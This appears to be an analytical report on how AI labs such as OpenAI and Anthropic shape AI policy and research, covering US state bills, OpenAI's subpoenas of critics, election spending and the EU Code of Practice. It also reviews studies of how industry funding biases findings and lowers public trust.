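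In December, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version much closer to SB 53. It cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million and dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it.

OpenAI has since built a general strategy on this convergence. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, calls it "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws until they amount to a national standard that Congress can adopt. He lists published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits as the essential elements, and warns against "policy creep" beyond them. A safety group can therefore count on OpenAI as an ally for a bill that resembles California's, but the company may oppose a bill that goes much further.

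Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire outside auditors every year, a requirement California had removed from SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly backed the Illinois bill. They may have accepted the requirement because audits were becoming harder to resist by 2026, or because they already worked with outside evaluators and could expect to pass.

### The auditing bills of 2026

California returned to audits with two linked bills, neither of which requires a lab to hire an auditor. SB 813 sets up a commission to write standards for judging AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors.

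Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes government-approved evaluators, sponsored SB 813. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the bill's supporters in July included the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, and the Alliance for Secure AI. Eticas, which audits algorithms and could gain business from the law, also supported it. No lab appears on the committee's list of supporters and opponents.

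An early version of the bill, from 2025, would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits if an approved body had certified their models, which could have made it very attractive to labs. Under the July 2026 amendments, a court may consider an audit but does not have to treat it as conclusive. Developers therefore still have a reason to get an audit, but it would not automatically let them avoid a trial.

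Encode won a smaller change. It withheld full support because the governor would have appointed nearly all of the commission's members. The bill's author agreed to let the Assembly speaker appoint one member to represent civil society and the Senate Rules Committee appoint one to represent workers. A group has more to bargain with when it makes its support conditional, as Encode did, than when it endorses a bill immediately.

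The trade groups' objections changed less than the bills did. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other associations had argued against AB 1405 on the grounds that the auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards. SB 813 would create those standards, but TechNet opposed it because it would add to a growing patchwork of state rules. The Chamber doubted that seven commissioners could understand every industry that uses AI, and wanted clearer procedures for adopting their standards. These are reasonable concerns about a new public body, but an association that objects to audits because there are no standards, and then objects to a bill that would create them, is probably hard to satisfy with any state bill.

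The Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) announced OpenAI's support for both bills on 9 September. Newsom signed them the same day, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. OpenAI's endorsement came too late to help in the legislature and could hardly have affected the governor's decision. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills it now supported, and said the recent jump in AI capabilities had made it reconsider. That is plausible after the summer's incidents, but OpenAI took little political risk by waiting.

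### What an endorsement is worth

Legislators use endorsements partly because they don't have time to master every bill. The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that a decision-maker can learn a lot from a biased adviser, especially when the adviser's recommendation goes against that bias.

Suppose a senator thinks a bill is equally likely to be workable or unworkable, and that a lab would endorse 40 percent of workable bills and 5 percent of unworkable ones. If the lab endorses this bill, she should raise her estimate that it is workable from 50 percent to about 89 percent (0.40 divided by 0.45). A safety group that strongly wants regulation might endorse 95 percent of workable bills and 80 percent of unworkable ones, so its support would raise her estimate only to about 54 percent.

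If she worries instead that the bill is too weak to protect anyone, she learns more from the safety group's endorsement, because a lab might be happy to support a weak bill. Labs and safety groups can therefore each supply credibility that the other lacks. Anthropic's support helped SB 53's sponsors answer the charge that their bill was impractical. OpenAI gained a well-known children's advocate as an ally on child safety when it joined with Common Sense Media, and Lehane cites the resulting measure as evidence of OpenAI's work for young people. The two worked together despite having differed over SB 53 in 2025, when Common Sense Media supported the bill and OpenAI asked for a way around much of it.

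The endorsement loses much of this value if the safety group depends on the lab's money. If the senator learns of that dependence, she should treat the endorsement more like the lab's own, even if the group's staff believe every word of it.

A group may also have to give up some of what it wants in a bill to win a lab's support, as the sponsors of SB 1047 found. That support can then make the group easier for opponents to attack. When David Sacks blamed Anthropic for the wave of state AI bills, groups that had worked on those bills for their own reasons could look like Anthropic's helpers. A group can protect itself by publishing its demands before a lab takes a position, so that anyone can check whether it later changed them to suit the lab.

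### OpenAI's subpoenas

While Encode was sponsoring SB 53, it was resisting a legal demand from OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs its competitor xAI, had sued OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a business. OpenAI used the lawsuit to subpoena documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, NBC News reported in October 2025.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy served him at home one evening in August. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, including messages about SB 53. Calvin accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics and to suggest that Musk was behind them all.

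OpenAI made a similarly broad demand of the Midas Project, a small watchdog group. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI asked for every text message and document relating to the company's restructuring. It also asked which former employees, congressional offices and potential investors the group had spoken to, according to Landymore, in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*.

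OpenAI's stated reason was that Musk might be secretly funding the groups. Kwon pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring, and argued that this raised fair questions about who was funding Encode. He also said the Midas Project had appeared "suddenly" around the time of Musk's lawsuit. Companies in litigation routinely subpoena outsiders who may have relevant documents, and lawyers often start with broad requests.

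Encode said Musk did not fund it. Johnston said he had never taken money from Musk or even spoken to him, and would gladly have told OpenAI so if it had asked. His group had also harshly criticised Musk's company xAI, which a front for Musk would be unlikely to do.

OpenAI had a legitimate question about funding, but bank records and donor lists could have answered it. A list of the congressional offices the Midas Project had contacted would reveal much about its lobbying strategy but little about whether Musk funded the group. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that the affair "doesn't seem great" and that saying so might risk his career.

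Calvin said he had not handed over the documents. No public evidence has emerged that Musk funded Encode or the Midas Project. It isn't clear whether OpenAI formally withdrew its demands or stopped pursuing them. California still enacted SB 53, and OpenAI still completed its restructuring in October 2025.

Johnston said insurance brokers refused to cover The Midas Project after news of its involvement in the lawsuit. Even if OpenAI never intended this, a small nonprofit that cannot get insurance may struggle to hire staff or publish accusations against a large company. Other groups could see that a critic might need a lawyer even if no court had found that it did anything wrong.

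### Public First and Leading the Future

By 2026 the argument over state AI laws had become an election fight, funded partly by lab money. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, set up Public First in late 2025. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, described it as having a network of super PACs supporting candidates who want to regulate AI. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4).

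In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action. It wrote that large sums had already gone to organisations opposing AI safeguards, while few groups were organising people in favour of them. Anthropic and Public First Action agree on four broad aims: transparency about frontier models, limits on exporting AI chips, targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks, and keeping state laws unless Congress passes stronger ones. Anthropic argued that these policies would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself.

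Anthropic later gave more to Public First Action, which had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. A group that gets half its money from Anthropic would have trouble campaigning for a law that Anthropic disliked. There is no public evidence that Anthropic directs the group's work, and Anthropic announced its first gift when it could have stayed anonymous. But officials who hear from Public First and Anthropic separately should not treat them as independent of each other.

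Leading the Future, the main network on the other side, wants one national framework for AI and opposes separate state rules. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their investment firm, which owns part of OpenAI, gave it a combined $50 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million, which OpenAI calls a personal donation.

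OpenAI says it has not donated to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and has no employee-funded political action committee. It also says it doesn't direct Leading the Future or have visibility into its operations. Lehane told Gold that OpenAI avoids giving to 501(c)(4) groups too, because it wants to keep control of its political spending. Campaign Legal Center nevertheless counts OpenAI among the donors behind the $180 million it reported. Its introduction gives no separate figure for OpenAI, so it doesn't disprove the company's denial.

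OpenAI's claim about campaigns should be read narrowly, because the company sponsored the California child-safety campaign, which concerned a proposed law rather than a candidate. The sponsorship is more consistent with Lehane's wish to control the company's spending than with the impression that OpenAI stays out of political campaigns.

The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future put $8 million towards defeating him in the June primary, while Public First spent $15 million to support him. Bores lost, although his side had spent almost twice as much. Brockman's money helped a campaign against the author of a law that OpenAI says it has supported. OpenAI employees objected strongly, and the Brockmans backed out of a second planned gift of $25 million.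 The episode shows that the company's stated policy differs from its president's giving, but also why outsiders find the separation hard to believe.

Public First's candidates did better in November, when 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won, including Wiener. It spent more than $63 million on the midterms. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates had won when the results were reported, with two races still uncalled. Its success rate was higher partly because it supported many candidates in safe seats, so these figures are weak evidence of which network changed more results. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that both networks largely withdrew from directly supporting candidates in most general elections.

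Encode and other groups sponsored Wiener's bill, Anthropic endorsed it, and a network that Anthropic heavily funds helped him win a seat in Congress, where he can write federal law. All of this could have happened without a deal, but it makes it harder for the advocacy groups to convince a sceptic that they would be as influential without a lab's support.

### The EU's Code of Practice

American labs and advocacy groups often meet legislators separately. The European Commission tried to bring such groups together in one process when it drew up the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the first meeting in September 2024, including labs, smaller companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the drafts,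 with Bengio among those responsible for the safety chapters.

Participants could send written comments on each draft and attend meetings with the chairs. Companies that provide AI models also had separate workshops with the chairs. The Commission explained that these companies were the Code's main addressees, since they would have to implement it. It promised to share minutes of the workshops with the other participants.

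Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that this gave large technology companies privileged access. They argued that civil society groups had far less opportunity for real discussion, and in the large meetings could do little more than submit questions online and vote for other people's. They believed the companies had used their access to weaken the Code.

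The Commission had a sensible reason to speak to the labs separately. A drafter who wants to require a test needs to know whether a lab can run it, and a lab may not explain its security arrangements in front of hundreds of people, including competitors. But this is a better reason for private sessions on technical details than for private discussions of which risks the Code should cover. Groups that read the minutes learn what a lab argued only after the meeting, when they can no longer respond in the room. The Commission could have given civil society groups equivalent workshops on the same questions.

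The drafts give the complaint some support. In the third draft, published in March 2025, the chairs moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory had to assess to a list of further risks to consider. Loss of control and help with biological weapons stayed on the compulsory list. AI safety organisations therefore kept more of what they wanted than civil rights groups did, although both counted as civil society. The chairs may have made the change on legal or scientific grounds, so the timing alone cannot show that the labs caused it.

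OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the final Code, which was published in July 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's refusal is some evidence that the labs did not simply write the Code for themselves.

The access also mattered outside Europe. That August, OpenAI asked Newsom to accept the Code in place of California's own requirements. OpenAI had discussed the Code's text in workshops closed to most of the other participants. If Newsom had agreed, Encode and the other sponsors of SB 53 would have had to rely on rules negotiated in Brussels, where California's legislators had no vote.

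## What funding does to research findings and agendas

Legislators who take advice from a lab-funded scholar have good reason to ask whether the money changed it. The scholar herself may not know, since she can sincerely believe her advice and still be at the hearing because she got a grant that a more critical colleague didn't. Most research on this problem concerns medicines and other older industries. It gives good reason to expect that lab money has some effect too, but nobody seems to have measured that effect directly.

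### Four routes from money to findings

A funder can change a field's findings by choosing which questions are studied. OpenAI did this openly when it tied its policy grants to proposals in its own paper. Even if every grantee answers honestly, researchers will learn a lot about portable benefits and little about whether developers should be liable for harm.

A funder can also choose researchers whose methods or opinions already suit it. The money doesn't change their views, but it lets them hire assistants, publish more and accept more invitations to speak. Hall and Deardorff's theory describes lobbying in a similar way, as a subsidy to legislators who already agree with the lobbyist.

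Researchers self-censor when they soften or drop a finding, without being asked, because they are thinking about the next grant. The METR and Redwood investigators who studied OpenAI's agents came close to admitting this when they wrote that needing good relations with companies had affected their judgement calls. They took no payment from OpenAI, so they were worried about future access rather than money.

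Direct pressure is when a funder asks for a change, blocks a paper or threatens to withdraw its funding. Barry Lynn thought Google had put pressure on New America, which Google denied. In medicine, the pressure can be written into the contract. Devji and Busse (2017), in *Cochrane in CORR*, write that industry-funded trials commonly have publication agreements that limit academic authors' independence.

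An email or a contract can prove direct pressure, but self-censorship leaves much less evidence because it consists of what researchers chose not to write. A funder's choice of questions and researchers is often public, but a list of grants doesn't show what the field would have studied without them. Critics of lab funding tend to look for direct pressure, the most scandalous of these influences. The choice of questions and researchers could easily have a larger effect without any misconduct.

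### How a field can shift when nobody changes their mind

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, explain how the choice of which researchers to fund can bias a whole field. They draw on the history of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Some researchers tested whether the drugs made the heart beat regularly and found that they did. Drug companies paid for much of this work, and doctors began to prescribe the drugs. Later studies found that the drugs increased deaths. They may have killed more than 100,000 patients, according to Zócalo Public Square's account of the case. The funded researchers had measured heartbeats accurately and would have done the same kind of work without the money, but less of it.

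Holman and Bruner built a formal model of a scientific community in which researchers use different methods, some more likely than others to give results that a company likes. The company funds the researchers who use those methods, which makes them more productive. Universities prefer to hire productive researchers, so the methods spread.

The bias depends on researchers using different methods and on universities hiring for productivity, both of which people usually consider healthy. If everyone used the same method, the company would have nobody in particular to favour, and if universities ignored productivity, the extra papers wouldn't lead to extra jobs.

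A simplified example shows how large the shift can be. Suppose 100 researchers study whether AI systems cause harm, and each publishes one paper a year. Fifty run stress tests, which put a system in difficult situations, and find harm 60 percent of the time. The other fifty run usage studies, which examine ordinary conversations, and find harm 20 percent of the time. Together they publish 30 + 10 = 40 papers a year that report harm, or 40 percent of the total.

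A lab now pays for usage studies, and the researchers who do them publish twice as much. Later, universities refill all 100 posts in proportion to each method's output, so a third go to people who run stress tests and two-thirds to people who do usage studies. The lab continues to fund usage studies after the posts are filled.

| Stage | Stress-test papers | Usage-study papers | Papers that report harm | Share |
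|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lab funding | 50 | 50 | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| The lab doubles the output of usage studies | 50 | 100 | 50 of 150 | 33% |
| New posts follow output, and funding continues | 33 | 133 | 47 of 167 | 28% |
| One more round of hiring | 20 | 160 | 44 of 180 | 24% |

If *p* is the proportion of papers that come from stress tests, the share of papers reporting harm is 0.6*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), or 0.2 + 0.4*p*. Each round halves the ratio of stress tests to usage studies, so the share keeps falling towards 20 percent, even though nobody has faked a result or changed methods. If the lab stopped paying after the first round of hiring, the share would recover only to 33 percent, because a third of the posts for people who ran stress tests would have been lost.

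These numbers depend on some strong assumptions:

- Journals publish every result, and readers count papers instead of judging their quality.
- The lab can tell who uses which method, and nobody else funds stress tests.
- Funding doubles output. If it raised output by only 10 percent, the share would fall from 40 to 39 percent in the first stage.
- Posts follow output exactly, and new staff keep using the method that got them hired.

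Real universities replace their staff slowly and look at more than the number of papers. A small programme of six-month policy grants is also much closer to the 10 percent case than to a doubling. But the direction of the shift doesn't depend on the exact numbers, and a lab that supports the same kind of work for ten years could change a small field considerably.

The example also doesn't show which method is better. Stress tests may exaggerate dangers that rarely arise in practice, and if so, the lab's funding has made the field's findings more accurate. The heart drugs were a disaster because a regular heartbeat turned out to be a poor guide to survival, which the research that companies favoured could not reveal.

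A foundation worried about AI can cause the same kind of shift. If it doubled the output of stress tests instead, the share of papers reporting harm would rise from 40 to 47 percent. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in AI safety, could have an effect like this even without asking grantees to change what they write. It has no product to sell, which removes one reason for bias, but its beliefs about AI could be another.

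Public funding doesn't necessarily fix the problem either, and Holman and Bruner warn that independent funding can make it worse without additional restrictions. Suppose a public agency rewards success by funding one extra paper for everyone who published two last year. All of those researchers do usage studies, because the lab doubled their output. They would now publish 150 papers to the stress testers' 50, and the share of papers reporting harm would fall from 33 to 30 percent. If the agency instead funded one extra paper from every researcher, the share would rise to 36 percent. To get it back to 40 percent, the agency would have to fund only stress tests, and for that it would need to know that the lab had skewed the research and in which direction.

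### Drug trials

Medicine offers the best evidence of a funding effect, a statistical association between who pays for research and what it concludes. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has examined it several times. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies that had other sponsors. Of these papers, 27 were not in an earlier version of the review.

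Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The second ratio has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.19 to 1.51, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored and independent studies did not clearly differ in their findings about harmful side effects.

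Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but their design only partly supports this causal claim because nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random. Companies may fund trials of drugs that they already have good reason to think will work. A public agency that tests less promising drugs would then report more failures even if everybody was honest.

In six of the papers, reviewers had checked whether each study's conclusions agreed with its own results. Company-sponsored studies' conclusions agreed less often, with a ratio of 0.83 (95 percent interval 0.70 to 0.98). If 90 of every 100 independent studies had conclusions that matched their results, about 75 of every 100 company-sponsored ones would. This is harder to explain by companies picking promising drugs, because a company that did so would get better results but would have no need for conclusions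 that went beyond them.

Standard checks for bias, such as whether patients knew which drug they were taking, did not explain the effect. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several other ways a sponsor can affect a study, including how it frames the question, analyses the data and chooses which results to report. For example, a company can compare its drug with a weak dose of a competitor's in a trial that is otherwise well run.

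A later study by the economist Tamar Oostrom better addresses the worry that manufacturers fund trials of more promising drugs, because it compares trials of the same drugs under different sponsors. The drugs still looked more effective when their manufacturer funded the trial. Drug Discovery News reports that the study offers strong evidence of publication bias, meaning that unfavourable trials were less likely to be published, though it could not fully account for unpublished trials.

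The closest equivalent in AI to a company-funded drug trial is a lab paying for an evaluation of its own model before release, or buying test problems, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. In both cases the sponsor owns the product and a good score helps to sell it. A grant to a think tank is less similar, because a trial has a control group and an outcome that others can count, while a paper on whether states should regulate AI rests mostly on judgement. This gives the author more room to please a funder and makes it harder to show that she did. The figure of 1.34 therefore shouldn't be applied to AI policy, where the true number could be higher or lower.

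### Corporate gifts and letters to regulators

Economists have also studied what nonprofits tell regulators after they receive corporate money, which is closer to the situation of a lab-funded think tank. When an American agency proposes a rule, anybody can send in comments, and the agency must consider them before it decides. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with records of grants from companies' charitable foundations, and found three patterns:

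- Shortly after a company gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company.
- When both commented on a rule, the nonprofit's comment resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. The two did not merely use the same words to argue opposite sides.
- When a company's recent grantees also commented, the agency's discussion of its final rule was closer to what the company had written.

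Suppose an agency proposes compulsory tests for AI systems that screen job applicants. A lab writes that voluntary standards would be enough, and a civil rights group that recently received a grant from the lab writes something similar. Bertrand and colleagues point out that such grants are legal and hard to trace, so an official reading both probably won't know about the grant and will think two very different organisations reached the same view independently.

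The study concludes that companies use grants strategically to get nonprofits to make favourable comments. The comments came after the grants, which supports this conclusion. But a company could also fund nonprofits that already agree with it and are about to become active on an issue. The grant would make a nonprofit more likely to comment because it could afford to, and its comment would resemble the company's even if the grant had not changed its views. In either case, the official receives two comments that appear independent. The study shows convincingly that funding and agreement go together, but it is less able to show whether companies persuade nonprofits or choose ones that already agree.

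The third pattern is also weaker evidence of influence than it may look, because agencies often discuss comments in order to reject them, so a company whose arguments fill the discussion may not have changed the rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

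*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) found that foundations linked to large companies gave in patterns similar to the companies' political donations. It estimated that 6.3 percent of corporate charitable giving was politically motivated, an amount equal to 35 percent of what companies spent on federal lobbying. It detected no political motive in the rest. These estimates are for large American corporations in general, not for OpenAI or Anthropic specifically.

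### Social media research

Meta and Google are AI labs that also own social media platforms, and outside researchers depend on them for data much as AI researchers depend on labs for models. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X through funding, employment or collaboration.

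Bak-Coleman and colleagues found such a tie for 49 percent of the papers, but a reader could have identified one from the paper itself in only 20 percent. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie that the journals' own rules covered. The definition is fairly broad, since it includes writing a paper with a company's employee, and a tie to Google counts even if the paper is about Facebook. But the method also missed a lot. When the researchers checked the CVs of the journals' academic editors, they found that public records had captured only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded those editors.

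The ties were concentrated in a way that fits Holman and Bruner's model. Only 21 percent of the authors had one. Bak-Coleman and colleagues measured company support in years of funding or collaboration, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79 percent of it. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had ties. About a third of the academic editors and about 30 percent of the reviewers whose names the journals published also had ties, so companies have often supported the people who judge new research in this field.

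Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, which often tests how users react to false headlines. They were unusually rare in research on how platforms work, which would be more likely to show that a platform's design causes harm. Papers on sharing misinformation received about half as many citations each as papers on platforms, but there were nearly twice as many of them, so the two topics had similar citation totals.

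Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show what caused any of this. Companies may seek out scientists who are already prominent, or their support may help make scientists prominent. Meta may fund a psychologist because she already studies headlines, in which case its money didn't change her interests. The researchers also did not test whether papers with company ties reached conclusions more favourable to the companies than other papers on the same topic. The study is good evidence that a field's agenda can align with a technology company's funding, but it doesn't show whether the funding changes findings.

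Even critics of industry influence find it hard to work in this field without industry money, and these critics disclosed small ties of their own. Google and Meta had each paid for accommodation at a conference that one or more of them attended, and two of them belong to a university centre that has received money from Microsoft.

### What AI policy experts believe

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports 17 interviews with AI policy experts, conducted in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, and the rest were with academics, researchers and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. None of the experts worked for a general-purpose AI developer at the time. The interviewer showed them a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

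Agenda-setting, or steering the debate towards some problems and solutions and away from others, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy aimed at policymakers came up in 13. Academic capture, in which companies influence academic research that in turn influences policy, came up in 10, and companies' control over information about their own systems came up in 9.

Some of the experts described selection in almost the same terms as Holman and Bruner. One, a former congressional staffer, said companies can support people who "genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs" and needn't pay anybody to change their mind. Another expected that researchers who use a company's computing power would do work useful to that company. Three said something similar could happen in think tanks.

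These counts record what informed people believed, not how often the influence occurs. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, and the table may have prompted some answers that the experts wouldn't have given on their own. People who work on AI policy may also have picked up the idea of academic capture from each other. But they can see things that no database contains, such as who attends a private dinner.

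Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. The study counts something as capture only if industry influenced policy and the result harms the public interest. The experts named 14 goals that regulation should serve, and people who disagree about the public interest will also disagree about whether industry has captured policy. Most of the experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, which David Sacks later accused Anthropic of doing. The interviews took place before the fights over SB 1047 and SB 53, so they are a better guide to opinion in early 2024 than to the labs' behaviour since.

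### Counting reports of capture

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms that can lead to capture, grouped into five categories, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers following the subject had collected 25 of the articles. The other 75 came from Reuters coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

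Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of the 27 mechanisms, with at least one in all but 11 of the articles. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate or knowledge, and "elusion of law", their term for actions such as ignoring a privacy rule or interpreting it in a self-serving way. Paying for research and education is only one of the mechanisms, so readers can learn very little about grants from the total.

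The choice of articles affected the results a good deal. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles that researchers had collected and in 3 percent of the Reuters articles. The movement of people between government and companies appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent, respectively. The 25 articles came from a larger set that researchers had gathered because it concerned regulation and capture, so the high numbers there are unsurprising. The Reuters figures also depend on what journalists find newsworthy, which includes copyright lawsuits but not a professor quietly dropping a research question.

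The list also includes behaviour that many people would consider ordinary politics or marketing. A company's public complaints about unfair rules can count as "playing victim", and exaggerated claims about its product can count as "hyping technologies". Two people read each of the 100 articles separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles, and for 35 they had none in common. They then discussed the disagreements and left out cases where they could not agree. This is a legitimate way to code difficult material, but a different pair of readers might have reached a noticeably different total.

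Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or how it affects regulation. That fits poorly with their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. There may be an emergency, but a count of news reports can't establish that. Their list of mechanisms is more useful than the count because investigators can use it to decide what to look for.

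Foundations, including MacArthur and Luminate, fund the group at Trinity College Dublin that led the study. Holman and Bruner's argument applies here too, since a foundation that worries about corporate power is likely to support people who study it. That is no reason to dismiss the work, and dismissing it on those grounds would mean dismissing much lab-funded research as well.

### The missing test

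No published study appears to test directly whether a lab's money changes the policy positions of the groups that receive it. Abdalla and Abdalla counted professors' ties to companies but did not compare the professors' conclusions. Wei's interviews and Birhane's news reports do not measure how often funding changes a conclusion.

Tran and colleagues come closest to assembling the necessary data, having collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI and extracted the evidence each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. This counts against the idea that companies dominate the process by overwhelming officials with technical studies, at least in public comments. Companies may still do so in private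 meetings, which the data don't cover.

But Tran and colleagues sorted the comments by the type of organisation that wrote them, not by its funders. A university centre that gets half its budget from a lab counts as a university, and a think tank with a lab grant counts as civil society. If the funding influenced their comments, Tran and colleagues would still have counted those comments as independent evidence from outside industry.

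Google named the first recipients of its Digital Futures grants in September 2023, so a researcher could compare what those think tanks told regulators before and after that date, using similar think tanks that received nothing as a control group. This would apply Bertrand and colleagues' method to AI. The study would need to track the number of comments and reports as well as their content, because a subsidy to groups that already agreed with Google would show up only in how much they published.

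OpenAI could enable a better test of funding's effects because it knows which applicants narrowly missed one of its 2026 policy grants. Those groups wanted the money and proposed work of similar quality to the winners', so they are a fairer comparison than groups that never applied. But 14 winners are too few for a firm answer. If six of 14 near-winners later published something critical of OpenAI and only three of the winners did, the difference could easily be chance. The test would need several rounds of grants, and OpenAI would have to show an outsider the list of rejected applicants.

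## What ties to a lab cost in public trust, and what refusing them costs

People may trust a researcher less when they learn that a lab funds her, even if the money never changes her conclusions. Her perceived independence matters to the labs too. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that people may see a company's own research as less legitimate than independent work. This gives companies a reason to support outside researchers, but if the support makes those researchers look less independent, the lab loses part of what it was paying for.

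### Doctors and drug trials

The best-known experiment on how funding ties affect trust in research comes from medicine. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) wrote summaries of trials of three invented drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. They varied how well each trial was designed and what the summary said about funding. Each summary either mentioned no funder or named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or a drug company with financial ties to the lead author. They approached 503 specialists in adult medicine, and 269 took part, according to a summary from NEJM, the medical journal that published the study.

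The doctors were good at telling strong trials from weak ones, but at every level of quality they had less confidence in the company-funded trials. Their odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one (an odds ratio of 0.52). If 50 of every 100 doctors would prescribe the drug after the NIH trial, about 34 would after the company's, a drop of about a third.

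The doctors' distrust worried Kesselheim and colleagues, who thought a trial's rigour should count for more than its funder, as the Petrie-Flom Center (2012) at Harvard reported. But the doctors had some justification, because Lundh and colleagues found that standard checks for bias did not explain why company-sponsored drug studies come out more favourably, so a careful reader can miss the problem. It is also unclear whether the doctors were reacting to the company funding or to the author's personal ties, because the disclosure combined the two.

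Other experiments have not found the same effect. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that such statements had a large effect on their confidence. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists rated an invented drug trial as equally reliable and relevant whether or not they learned a company had funded it. Psychiatrists who received company money or visits from sales representatives found the trial more credible than their colleagues did.

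### Economists and the American public

*The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of ties by surveying 1,500 American adults and two groups of academic economists. Of the 3,051 leading economists contacted, 18 percent responded, as did 8 percent of the 12,336 others. Participants read nine short descriptions of research findings and rated how much they believed each one. They then learned about a possible conflict of interest, whose details varied at random, and reported how it changed their trust.

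Trust in the economics findings fell by about 30 percent on average, with falls of 34 percent among the public, 29 percent among ordinary economists and 25 percent among leading economists. Barrios and colleagues counted "somewhat" less trust as a 20 percent fall and "seriously" less as a 50 percent fall, so the differences between ties are more informative than the exact percentages.

| What participants learned | Average change in trust |
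|---|---|
| An interested company paid the author a $10,000 consulting fee | −37% |
| An interested company paid the author a $1 million consulting fee | −44% |
| The study used a company's private data, and its findings favoured the industry | −27% |
| The study used a company's private data, and its findings did not favour the industry | −13% |
| A company supplied the data and could review the paper before release | −52% |
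| A company supplied the data and gave up the right to review the paper | +12% |

Increasing the money a hundredfold lowered trust by only seven more percentage points. Barrios and colleagues think this is more consistent with people suspecting researchers of motivated reasoning, where they sincerely find what suits them, than of selling their results. So a think tank may gain little by pointing out that its lab grant was small.

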